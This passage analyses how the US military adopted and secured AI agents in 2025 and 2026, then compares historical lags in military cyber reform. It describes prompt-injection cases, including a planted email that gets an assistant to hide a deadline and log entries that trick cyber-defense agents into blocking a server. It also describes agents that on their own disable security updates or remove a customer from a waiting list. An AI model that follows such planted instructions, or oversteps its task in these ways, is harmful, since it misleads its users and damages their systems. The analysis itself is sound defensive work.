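The alternative to a fix is containment, which means limiting what a hijacked agent can do. CAISI's request for information (Federal Register, 2026) mentions that some organizations already give agents only the privileges they need and build their systems on zero trust. Willison (2026) endorsed running coding agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network connections, monitoring them and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach.

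Each of these measures has drawbacks, which Brodt and colleagues tried to assess. They rate isolated environments as real prevention, but say they are expensive to build and heavily restrict what the agent can do. Restricting the agent to the tools it needs for each step reduces its usefulness less, but only limits the damage. Asking a person to approve important actions is easier to add, but people make mistakes, and an officer who has approved forty routine requests in a day may not read the next one carefully.

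Containment also protects files better than it protects the judgment of people who rely on the agent. In one of the competition's scenarios, a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No data was sent out, so a ban on outgoing mail wouldn't have helped. If the agent had been unable to mark messages as read, the message would have stayed unread in the inbox, but the summary could still have omitted it. David C recommends logging the model's input and output as well as its actions, which would let an investigator find the omission afterwards. Catching it in time would require somebody to check the original messages, which the officer started using the agent to avoid reading.

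## How defense organizations have used and secured AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a generative AI platform to its workforce, and Congress ordered the department to write a security policy covering prompt injection. By mid-April 2026 Pentagon staff had built more than 100,000 agents on the platform, but the policy wasn't due until June.

### A platform and a law

The GenAI.mil platform began with Google's Gemini models. By March 2026 all the military services preferred it to other generative AI tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’*.

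The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Three of its sections are binding rules on AI security:

- Section 1512 gave the defense secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The list of threats in US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) includes "adversarial prompt injection", along with data leakage, model tampering and jailbreaks. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring AI systems. The secretary owed Congress a report on the department's existing practices by August 31.
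- Section 1513 orders a security framework for contractors that develop or host AI for the department, and a change to purchasing rules so that they have to follow it. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) mentions "adversarial tampering" but not prompt injection. It also requires the secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development. The framework has no deadline, though a progress update was due in 180 days.
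- Section 1515 gives the department a year, until December 18, 2026, to add AI to the cybersecurity training of troops and civilian staff, according to the summary of US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but the law covers them in section 1513.

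By August 2025, the Pentagon's chief information officer had already issued a guide to adapting standard security controls for AI systems, from purchase to disposal. The guide is advisory and is meant for the systems' owners.

### The order to move fast

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. Much of the memorandum consists of direct orders, so it is also a binding rule.

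Hegseth started seven "pace-setting projects", two of them about agents. Agent Network develops agents for managing battles and advising commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Enterprise Agents is writing a playbook for building office agents quickly and securely. The intended users of each project had six months, until July 9, to give a first demonstration.

Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what their owners intend. The memorandum doesn't mention hijacking, but several of its orders affect the risk of it.

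One requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This could improve security, because newer models have mostly resisted prompt injection better than older ones. But some new models have done worse on some tests, and 30 days leaves little time to identify them.

Another order requires officials who deny a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. Attackers can steal more through an agent that has access to more data.

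The memorandum also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The board can't waive section 1512, but it might be able to waive a safeguard in the resulting policy that the law doesn't require.

The AI office also has to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Funding then depends mainly on usage and mission impact. There is no equivalent measure of security, so an office that spends two months attacking its own agent before release will probably just look slow.

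Speed and security needn't conflict, however. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree on AI cybersecurity, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI requires the military to employ it "securely". In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, offers a framework for program managers, who have to satisfy both Hegseth's memorandum and the law.

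### Over 103,000 agents in five weeks

On March 10, 2026, the Pentagon added a tool called Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. Staff can use it to build an AI agent by describing what they want in ordinary language, without writing code. The Pentagon offered it to all three million of its employees, who can share their agents with colleagues for immediate use.

Within five weeks, Pentagon workers had built more than 103,000 agents, or about 3,000 a day, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*). The agents had run 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 each, where a session is one person using one agent once. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions, so many of the others were probably experiments that people tried only a few times.

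The number of agents is a poor measure of the danger. Popular agents draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation will need, and a person is meant to review the drafts. An outsider has nowhere to plant instructions for an agent that reads only official documents. Public accounts don't show how many of the 103,000 agents have the dangerous combination of access to outside material, access to private data and a way to send messages.

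The Pentagon had also expected to add Anthropic's models to GenAI.mil, but it cut ties with the company in a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic had concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued the day before Agent Designer came out.

The dispute narrowed the choice of models, though it wasn't about hijacking. In Gray Swan's competition in late 2025, attacks succeeded least often against an Anthropic model and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has released newer models since, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the agents on GenAI.mil.

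Officials said they had plenty of safeguards. The Pentagon had authorized the agents for unclassified work at "Impact Level 5", a security rating one official described as rigorous. Robert Malpass, a deputy in the AI office, praised the team that tests AI workflows for safety and reliability, and added that he was "on team 'Go Fast'". A colleague, Andrew Mapes, argued that the military couldn't wait five to ten years to bring in something new.

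The authorization gives assurance about ordinary security, such as who can log in and how the system stores data. It gives less assurance about hijacking, because a hijacked agent does its damage from inside an authorized system.

### Advice to begin with low-risk tasks

Seven weeks after Agent Designer appeared, American and allied security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. NSA (2026) announced it on April 30 and encouraged defense organizations, among others, to adopt its recommendations. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

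- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from careless setup. If software checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, for instance, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed.
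- Behavior risks cover agents that do harmful things, with or without an attacker. This category includes prompt injection, but also an agent that turns off security updates because it has orders to keep a server running.
- Structural risks come from connections. One compromised agent can pass false information or malicious instructions to others that trust it.
- Accountability risks arise because long chains of automated decisions, and the enormous logs they produce, make it hard to find out what caused an action.

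Joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to widen their access gradually. It recommends that a person approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. It also recommends that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

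If the army base's supply office followed this advice, its agent could still summarize the morning's email, but an officer would have to approve every outgoing message. The agent probably couldn't open the folder of delivery schedules. The boot seller's hidden request would fail unless the officer approved it by mistake.

The agencies also concede that methods for testing agents are immature. Test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". These limits give reason to doubt Malpass's confidence in his test team, since even a diligent team may lack tests that predict how an agent will hold up against a new attack.

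The agencies want organizations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until better methods exist. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so Pentagon staff had a binding order from their secretary to hurry and nonbinding advice from the department's own experts to go slowly.

### What became of the deadlines

It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon finished the section 1512 policy by June 16. The department could have issued one internally, as the Joint Chiefs did with their first cyberspace doctrine. The report to Congress was still outstanding about three weeks before its August 31 deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, and it is also unclear whether it arrived on time.

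The contractor framework required by Section 1513 has probably suffered a setback. Congress told the Pentagon to base it, as far as possible, on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors prove that they meet security standards. On July 13 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that program, which was due to start on November 10, and began a review meant to reduce paperwork without weakening security. The framework may have to wait for the outcome.

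The department did issue a binding rule on a related subject. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on September 8. Developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input," review it for vulnerabilities, and record which models they used. A person must approve AI-made changes to security-critical functions. Staff may not put non-public code into AI services that the Pentagon hasn't approved.

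These rules would limit some of the damage from a hijacked coding agent, because a reviewer might notice the malicious code. But they apply to an AI system's output, and Harper's account of the 37-page instruction mentions no rule about what the system reads, which is where hijacking starts.

On November 17 Mark Gorak, who works on the cyber workforce in the Pentagon chief information officer's office, announced that AI would become a "fundamental requirement" in training for all cybersecurity jobs. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reports that the Pentagon was about 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

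The announcement matches part of section 1515, which also covers staff outside cybersecurity. Gorak talked about candidates using AI to finish a skills test in time, which is a different skill from recognizing an agent that an outsider is steering. Clerks and supply officers may be the people most likely to encounter such an agent, since anyone on GenAI.mil can build an agent.

Congress may add to these rules. Section 1501 of a House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the 2027 defense act would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. Section 1512 of the draft would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, whereas section 1512 of the 2026 act covers AI security. Both provisions in the draft are proposals and are not binding.

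The reporting program could matter a great deal because, without a duty to report, a unit building an agent may never learn what went wrong with another unit's similar agent.

### The Army's cyber agents

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for cyber operations. A colonel led the task force, which started with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians. They began with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks, and by October the task force had planned an entire team of agents, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*.

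The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the military network. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said his command treats each agent like a new human operator, starting with narrow permissions that expand as it learns. He described the plan as gradually reducing the guardrails.

Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is encouraging about misbehavior, but it is little evidence that the agents would resist hijacking. A new recruit who has followed orders for six months will probably follow them in the seventh, but an agent with the same record might still obey the first well-written malicious instruction it reads. Past good behavior is therefore a weak reason to loosen an agent's limits unless somebody has also been attacking it.

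Project Griffin, the Army's pilot for agents that respond to intruders automatically, has a more detailed public design than any other military agent project described here. Suppose a sensor reports that a laptop in the supply office is contacting an unknown server at two in the morning. The Army's request to industry, as Lawrence and SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) describe it, would have the system work roughly like this:

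1. The agents read the sensor data and judge whether the contact is an attack or a false alarm.
2. They compare their confidence with thresholds that administrators can set, adjust and audit. Low confidence might only alert an analyst, while high confidence might let the agents cut off the laptop.
3. To act, they send a command to security software that the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender. The commands fall into seven groups, which include changing firewall rules and patching vulnerabilities.
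4. The system records every action in an audit trail.
5. If something looks wrong, an administrator can press a "master kill switch", which stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds. An undo function reverses commands that the agents have already sent.

Army officials recognized that the agents themselves were a risk. Wayne Sok, the product manager for the Army's defensive cyber systems, asked companies to help ensure that the agents didn't give attackers more to attack. He called the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face a "reality check", and pointed out that nobody had intended it, whereas an enemy would be trying to break in.

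Agents like these are unusually exposed to hijacking because they have to read what intruders leave behind. An intruder can put an instruction in a file name or a log entry. For example, a log entry could convince the agents that the base's mail server is the source of an attack, leading them to block it.

The undo function would reconnect the server, and the audit trail would help investigators find the cause, provided it records what the agents read as well as what they did. The kill switch would help only if somebody noticed in time. The confidence thresholds might not help at all, because if the AI model produces the score, planted text can raise that too. The public accounts don't explain how the system would calculate it.

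Routing every action through existing security software is probably the design's best protection. If the agents can do nothing else, a hijacker can misuse only those seven groups of commands. Some of these are powerful, though. An attacker who got the agents to open a firewall for an hour could copy files out, and no undo function could reverse the theft.

After receiving more than 100 proposals, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to share a $2.6 million pilot in AI-enabled cybersecurity (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). World Wide Technology is working with another firm, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Each connection also gives attackers another target.

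Army Cyber Command will run the system through a second group, Task Force Secure. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, acknowledged that autonomous agents raise unsettled policy and legal questions. The Army wants the agents to work alongside a human operator at first, and perhaps alone later.

### Why agents strain zero trust

The Pentagon aims to have the minimum version of zero trust, a security approach that checks every user, device and request, in place by September 2027. Agents make this harder. Zero trust works best when administrators know in advance what each user needs, but an agent decides on its steps as it goes. Zero trust also depends on knowing who is making a request, but an agent often acts under its owner's name.

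Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the American intelligence agencies, described a conflict between zero trust and AI agents on August 10, 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Zero trust was supposed to give users the least access possible, he said, but an agent that works independently seems to need access to everything its task might involve. He thought the only way to reconcile the two was a common identity system that would give each agent something like a digital birth certificate. The government didn't have one that worked across agencies, and Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools that fall.

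The supply office's agent uses the officer's credentials, so the logs record the agent's actions as the officer's. If the agent had its own identity, an administrator could give it fewer permissions than the officer and switch it off without locking the officer out. Investigators would also know immediately that the agent had sent the boot schedule.

However, verifying an agent's identity doesn't stop hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has its genuine birth certificate. The benefit comes from narrowing the agent's permissions, which brings back Cossa's dilemma. If the supply agent is free to look anywhere, it isn't safe to expose it to email from strangers.

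The April guidance is less pessimistic about zero trust than Cossa is. It recommends extending zero trust to agents by giving each one a cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when a job is done, and by checking every request afresh. It also recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent not on it.

The advice is sound but hard to apply at the Pentagon's scale. Its staff were creating about 3,000 agents a day that spring, and the department still lacked a modern identity system for its people.

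At the same event, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, described a different weak point: people who are tired or careless. He expects attackers to target them increasingly, and he wants networks that detect a compromise in minutes and defend themselves. Human approval, the safeguard most often proposed for agents, is vulnerable to such attacks because it depends on the same people.

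### Rules for rogue agents

In the summer and fall of 2026, officials issued advice faster when agents misbehaved without an attacker than when attackers hijacked agents. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the Hugging Face incident with a notice that repeated much of the April guidance, including the advice to begin with lower-risk uses. The notice listed prompt injection among the dangers of agents, although the incident did not involve it.

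In October the United States issued its own advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The document sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, containing and reporting incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. It is mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices are voluntary.

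A footnote excludes hijacking from "control incidents," which the agencies define as incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. An agent that obeys a prompt injection falls outside this definition because it is following an adversary's instructions.

The distinction makes sense for finding causes, but the two failures can look identical at first, so an organization may need to start responding before it knows which manual applies.

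Many of the recommended controls would work in either case. The agencies advise giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list, building ways to shut them down quickly, and testing these controls by attacking them before use.

A third set of warnings concerns attackers who run their own agents. On November 30 CISA issued an alert about software packages that automate hacking with AI agents, and the FBI followed a day later with a six-step defense plan. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA believes these packages use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. The usual remedy is to patch and respond faster. Defenders may use agents like Griffin's to do so, which adds to the pressure to deploy agents before securing them.

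### A new command, but no doctrine

The largest new organization of the period is meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Hegseth proposed this four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30, 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a November 30 memorandum gave its planners until December 4 to send instructions to the joint force, until December 31 to consult Congress on new powers and until January 7, 2027, to nominate a commander. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, though it needs legislation to become a full combatant command.

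The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Its mission statement doesn't mention software agents or their security, so the command doesn't count as a response to hijacking. Task Force Lexington doesn't count either, since its job is to build agents. No publicly known military organization appears to exist mainly to protect agents from hijacking.

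The table lists the main American documents and how each treats the problem.

| Document | Date | Status | Treatment of hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 defense act, section 1512 | December 18, 2025 | Binding rule | Orders a policy that covers prompt injection |
| 2026 defense act, section 1513 | December 18, 2025 | Binding rule | Covers "adversarial tampering" by contractors' attackers |
| AI strategy memorandum | January 9, 2026 | Strategy with binding orders | None |
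| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | April 30, 2026 | Advisory guidance | Covers prompt injection and ways to limit its damage |
| Instruction on software development | September 8, 2026 | Binding rule | None reported |
| Practices for rogue agents | October 2026 | Advisory guidance | Set aside in a footnote |
| CISA alert on attackers' agents | November 30, 2026 | Advisory guidance | Concerns a different threat |

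None of these documents is doctrine. The newest edition of Joint Publication 3-12, the main American doctrine for cyberspace operations, dates from December 2022, three months after prompt injection got its name. No public joint or service doctrine appears to address agent hijacking. In early September, officials were previewing a new Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasizes offensive operations and AI adoption, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even if that strategy mentioned hijacking, it would only set aims, not doctrine.

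The January memorandum started work that could lead to doctrine. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an officer to develop AI tools and fighting concepts together, and the Joint Staff has to report on the results every quarter. The officers' task is to find new ways of using AI. The memorandum doesn't require them to study how agents fail, though they may learn this along the way.

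The allies are in a similar position. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the April guidance, which doesn't bind the Ministry of Defence. NATO itself didn't help write it, though three of its members' governments did. NATO published its first doctrine for cyberspace operations in January 2020, before the term "prompt injection" existed.

Australia has published the most follow-up advice. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted, and then couldn't undo it. The directorate advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

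## How long adaptation took and what triggered it

Five shocks between 1997 and 2020 led to enough responses with known dates for a comparison. They are the NSA's Eligible Receiver exercise, the agent.btz infection of classified networks, the attacks on Estonia, Russia's interference in the 2016 American election and the SolarWinds break-ins.

For example, the months in the agent.btz row run from October 2008. The Pentagon released Joint Publication 3-12 internally in February 2013, 52 months later. The ban on removable drives came after 1 month, Gates's order for Cyber Command after 8, the command's opening after 19 and a fully capable Cyber Mission Force after about 115.

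The table gives all the lags in months. For new organizations it uses the date of opening, not the date of the order.

| Shock | First order | New organization | Published doctrine | Working force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver, June 1997 | 2 | 18 | 16 | No clear date |
| agent.btz, October 2008 | 1 | 19 | 52 | About 115 |
| Estonia, April 2007 | 9 | 13 | 153 | About 190 (Estonia's plan) |
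| Election interference, November 2016 | 21 | 18 to 24 | 19 | Already being built |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | 5 | 13 | None known after 71 | 81 (planned) |
| **Median** | 5 | 18 | 52 | 115 |
| **Range** | 1 to 21 | 13 to 24 | 16 to 153 | 81 to 190 |

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The column for the first order is the most reliable, though the orders in it are very different. After Eligible Receiver, the order was the Joint Chiefs' instruction on reporting incidents, which GAO credited to its own earlier audit. For Estonia, it was NATO's first cyber defense policy. For the election, it was NSPM-13, which let the president delegate authority over cyber operations. For SolarWinds, the table uses Biden's executive order of May 2021, because CISA's order on the day of the discovery bound only civilian agencies.

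The organization column looks so steady only because the table counts the research center in Tallinn, which commands no forces, as the response to the attacks on Estonia. NATO didn't agree to set up its Cyberspace Operations Centre until about 127 months after the attacks. Using that date instead leaves the median at 18 or 19 months but raises the top of the range from 24 to 127. The election entry is a span because General Nakasone formed the Russia Small Group at some point between taking over Cyber Command in May 2018 and that November's vote.

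Two of the doctrine lags are probably too short. The Joint Chiefs had a draft of their 1998 doctrine before Eligible Receiver could have prompted one, and nothing public ties the June 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-12 to the election. SolarWinds led to a strategy but no known doctrine, so the median of 52 months counts its lag as longer than the 71 months elapsed so far. Excluding the two doubtful lags would raise the median to at least 71 months. The agent.btz lag also grows, to 72 months, if it is measured until outsiders could read the publication. FCW's *New cyber doctrine shows more offense, transparency* (2014) dates that public release to October 21, 2014.

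The working-force column has one completed case and two plans, so its median is little more than the agent.btz figure. That figure may understate how long the Pentagon took. According to Warner, the Cyber Mission Force had 5,094 active-duty troops and civilians at the start of 2020, about 1,100 fewer than planned, a year and a half after it supposedly reached full capability. The Estonian entry, from Blessing, is the armed forces' goal of having a fully capable cyber command of 300 people by 2023. It applies only to Estonia, because NATO has no cyber force of its own.

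Five cases are too few for precise estimates in any column. If they were independent random draws from a larger population of shocks, the chance that all five fell on the same side of the population's median would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16. The median time to a first order would therefore probably lie between 1 and 21 months, the shortest and longest times observed. But the cases aren't independent. Four of the five are American, and by 2016 the United States already had the command that agent.btz had helped to create.

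Blessing's statistical analysis covers far more countries (155), but it measures how long militaries stayed at each stage of building a cyber force. The 58 countries that had a first cyber force by 2018 typically took about 122 months to move on from it. Only 17 had reached the final stage, a cyber force at the top level of the military. Blessing also gives an average of 196 months for the whole process, but that figure seems to include years before a country had any cyber force, so it isn't comparable with a lag measured from a shock.

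### The cases that never became famous

People remember agent.btz partly because the creation of Cyber Command followed it. A list of famous cyber shocks is therefore largely a list of intrusions that led to reform, and it will make intrusions seem more likely to cause reform than they are. The definition of a cyber shock adds to this bias by excluding intrusions that didn't make leaders see a weakness they had tolerated.

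The obvious omissions from the table are Titan Rain and the 2015 theft of American personnel records. Intruders took large amounts of material in both cases, and neither led to a known military order, organization or doctrine aimed at the weakness. Adding both as cases with no response raises the median time to a first order from 5 months to 9, and to new doctrine from 52 months to at least 71. The median for a new organization stays at 18 or 19 months.

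Some reforms, such as the creation of China's Strategic Support Force in 2015 and Britain's National Cyber Force in 2020, had no obvious triggering attack. They can't be included in the table because there is no attack to measure from, but they matter for judging what triggers reform. If armed forces often reorganize without a shock, some of the reforms that followed shocks would have happened anyway.

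The best evidence on how often countries create military cyber units after an attack comes from Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, which covers 95 countries that had been victims of known cyber operations and counts each country in each year separately. Countries that had experienced a cyber incident within the previous three years created a military unit for network operations in 19 of 194 country-years, or 9.8 percent. Countries without a recent incident did so in 32 of 1,041 country-years, or 3.1 percent.

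A recent attack roughly tripled the chance of a new unit, but 32 of the 51 new units, nearly two-thirds, appeared without one. Rich, heavily networked countries probably attract more attacks and are also more likely to build cyber units, which would produce a correlation even if attacks had no effect. The count of units that appeared without a recent attack may also be too high, because governments hide intrusions. Japan's reported breach of 2020 stayed out of the newspapers until 2023, so a dataset built before then would not have linked it to Japan's new cyber command of 2022.

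A new unit is also only one of the four responses. Craig's figures say nothing about whether attacks speed up doctrine or training.

### Civilians, careers and costs

Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, which predates cyber commands. He argues that armed forces left to themselves prefer their routines, and that a defeat, or the fear of one, brings in civilians who force them to change. Civilians lack the expertise to write doctrine, so they rely on officers who agree that change is necessary, whom Small Wars Journal (2025) calls mavericks.

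None of the five shocks was a military defeat, but several of the responses needed civilian pressure. That pressure is clearest after SolarWinds, when Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a zero trust strategy. The 2018 changes also fit this pattern fairly well, since Congress and the White House loosened the rules while officers at Cyber Command supplied the idea of persistent engagement. In Cyber Command's creation, Gates could be seen as the civilian and General Alexander as the maverick. Warner usefully corrects that account by insisting that the command's own leaders and operations shaped later decisions and that it was no "passive medium" for other people's visions.

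Estonia's national command only partly fits Posen's account. Blessing interviewed people involved and found that civilians in the defense ministry had drawn up the plan with sympathetic officers, much as Posen would expect, but that the armed forces put up little resistance. Most of the opposition came from the ministry's own middle managers, who feared that their computer services would suffer if the staff moved to a military command. The chief of defense, Riho Terras, needed no persuading. According to one former official, he came to see the command as his possible legacy, and others expected his successor to care more about tanks.

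Terras is closer to the kind of person Stephen Rosen had in mind. Rosen thinks that civilian leaders and better intelligence about enemies have little influence on innovation. In his view, innovation depends on senior officers redefining how their service will fight and creating promotion paths for younger officers who fit the new approach. These changes come more easily in peacetime and often take decades, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026).

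Eligible Receiver fits Rosen's theory best, because a senior officer created the shock to win an argument. General Minihan had failed for years to get other officers to take computer security seriously, and as head of the NSA he spent a year getting permission to attack the Pentagon's networks.

The fate of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron also supports Rosen. Minihan had pushed for the unit, and the Air Force formed it in 1995 under Colonel Rhoads, a fighter pilot. In June 1998 the service decided to close it to save money and positions, and its work went back to an intelligence organization. Its members had no cyber career to pursue. The Air Force created a career field for cyberspace officers only in April 2010, when it converted more than 3,000 communications officers at once. The Navy set up a comparable corps that year, and the Army did not open a cyber branch until 2014, almost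 two decades after the first squadron formed.

But the career paths mostly followed Gates's 2009 order, which required the services to supply forces to Cyber Command. Here a civilian decision determined when the slow work of building careers began. Rosen's doubts about the influence of intelligence on enemies also fit agent.btz badly, because the discovery of a foreign program on classified networks almost certainly sped up the merger of the two task forces.

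Posen and Rosen mostly argue about who brings about change, while Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, examines what a state needs to adopt a new way of fighting. It needs the money to buy or build the technology, and an organization that can absorb changes in recruiting, training and operations. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so most navies stopped competing or turned to alternatives such as submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganization, according to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Horowitz estimates a military's capacity for change partly from how broadly it defines its goals and how much it spends on experiments, according to *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies.

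By this standard, a cyber unit is easy to announce but hard to make useful. Across the 95 countries Craig studied, the number of military units for network operations rose from 5 in 2000 to 63 in 2017, which is notably fast compared with the spread of battleships, carriers or nuclear weapons. But few of the states with such units carry out significant operations. The response to agent.btz shows the same difference. Banning USB drives took only a message, and Cyber Command could start with staff from two existing task forces. The Cyber Mission Force required four services to change how they trained and assigned thousands of people, and it took more than five years to go from approval to full capability.

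Blessing tested Horowitz's theory on six episodes in the development of American cyber forces and found weak support in one and none in the other five. For example, closing Joint Forces Command in 2011 freed resources and a place under an unwritten limit of ten top-level commands, but the Pentagon didn't promote Cyber Command to that level until 2018. Blessing argues that the promotion took so long because commanders thought Cyber Command was immature until they saw what it could do in the campaign against ISIS.

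That criticism is fair when Horowitz's theory is used to explain when officials make decisions, but less damaging when it is used to explain how long the work takes afterwards. Blessing was also comparing the theory with his own, which is based on the size of the military. In any case, Horowitz set out to explain which states adopt an innovation, so using his theory to time individual steps goes beyond its original purpose.

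The three theories explain little about the fastest responses. Strategic Command, for example, banned USB drives under authority it already had, without needing a new theory of war, a maverick or a promotion path.

### Why maintenance stayed in the background

The delays in the slowest column may also reflect which work the armed forces reward. They have long ranked patching, password management and other upkeep below work aimed at an enemy, and Rebecca Slayton's 2021 history of American military cyber expertise helps explain why.

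Skills in attacking networks, detecting intruders and responding to them developed largely in signals intelligence units, while communications units maintained the networks. Military careers favor people whose work counts as fighting, but communications counted as support, and a successful patch produces nothing that a commander can see.

The harm from this preference was visible early. In 1999 Air Force investigators found that most of the previous year's worst intrusions, those that gave the attacker full control of a computer, had happened because people didn't follow security policies or warnings. The investigators could definitely classify only 13 percent as unpreventable.

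The first joint task force still didn't treat prevention as its job. Representatives of DISA, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, wanted it to look for weaknesses as well as respond to attacks. In October 1998 Jason Healey, then an Air Force captain, wrote that preventing intrusions wasn't part of the task force's warfighting role and that the services had "strongly resisted" including it. A year later its operations chief said, "We don't fix computers."

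Rhoads's squadron similarly favored offense. He recalled that it spent most of its mission time on offense, although its official history emphasized defense. At a 1998 exercise, the attackers easily overwhelmed the defenders. Members of the squadron had to serve on defense before they could attack. A National Research Council committee that watched the exercise pointed out that the NSA did the reverse, requiring people to break codes before they could design them, because it considered defense harder.

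Formal status came later and didn't settle the matter. When the Air Force created its cyberspace field in 2010, it drew mostly on communications officers, because the electronic warfare and intelligence communities wouldn't give up their people. The maintainers were now "operators" on paper, but some of their colleagues objected that the word no longer meant anything. One officer complained in a survey that the service was turning "support" and "maintenance" into dirty words. In the Army, the new cyber branch of 2014 ranked as a combat arm, while many of the specialists who secured its networks stayed in support fields.

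Joint doctrine has included maintenance among cyberspace operations since 2013, and it doesn't rank attack above maintenance. Slayton's evidence suggests that the doctrine had limited effect on careers. It also had limited effect on the work. In 2015 the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs started an initiative to improve security habits, after attributing about 80 percent of incidents to poor user practices, poor management and poorly built networks. GAO found in 2020 that the Pentagon hadn't completed seven of the initiative's 11 tasks, all due in 2016. Under a second plan from 2015, nobody knew the status of seven tasks because nobody was responsible for them.

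Low status can't be the whole reason. Old equipment made some of the tasks difficult, and an organization with millions of users would struggle with them even if its system administrators had high status. Slayton's history is about the United States, so it doesn't show that Russia or Japan had the same trouble. Still, low status helps explain why the Pentagon could form a command in 19 months but remain far from a working zero trust network more than four years after SolarWinds. Much of zero trust is maintenance work, such as managing inventories, identity records and configurations, and replacing old software.

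### Fast orders, slow forces

The median time was shortest for orders, followed by organizations, doctrine and forces, and this ranking held under every alternative date considered here. First orders took one or two months when an intrusion or exercise hit the military's own networks and someone already had the authority to command changes. They took longer when they needed consent from 26 governments or changed what the president allowed.

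New organizations usually opened within two years because they began with people who were already doing related work. Doctrine tended to come later, as Young complained in 2010 about Cyber Command and as also happened at NATO. After Eligible Receiver, however, the doctrine came out two months before the new organization opened because it was already in draft. Building a working force seems to take many years, though the response to agent.btz is the only completed example.

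The shocks most often sped up plans that already existed. The Tallinn center, the merger of the American cyber task forces and the zero trust design were all under discussion beforehand. Eligible Receiver is a partial exception, since the Pentagon had warnings but nobody in charge of acting on them.

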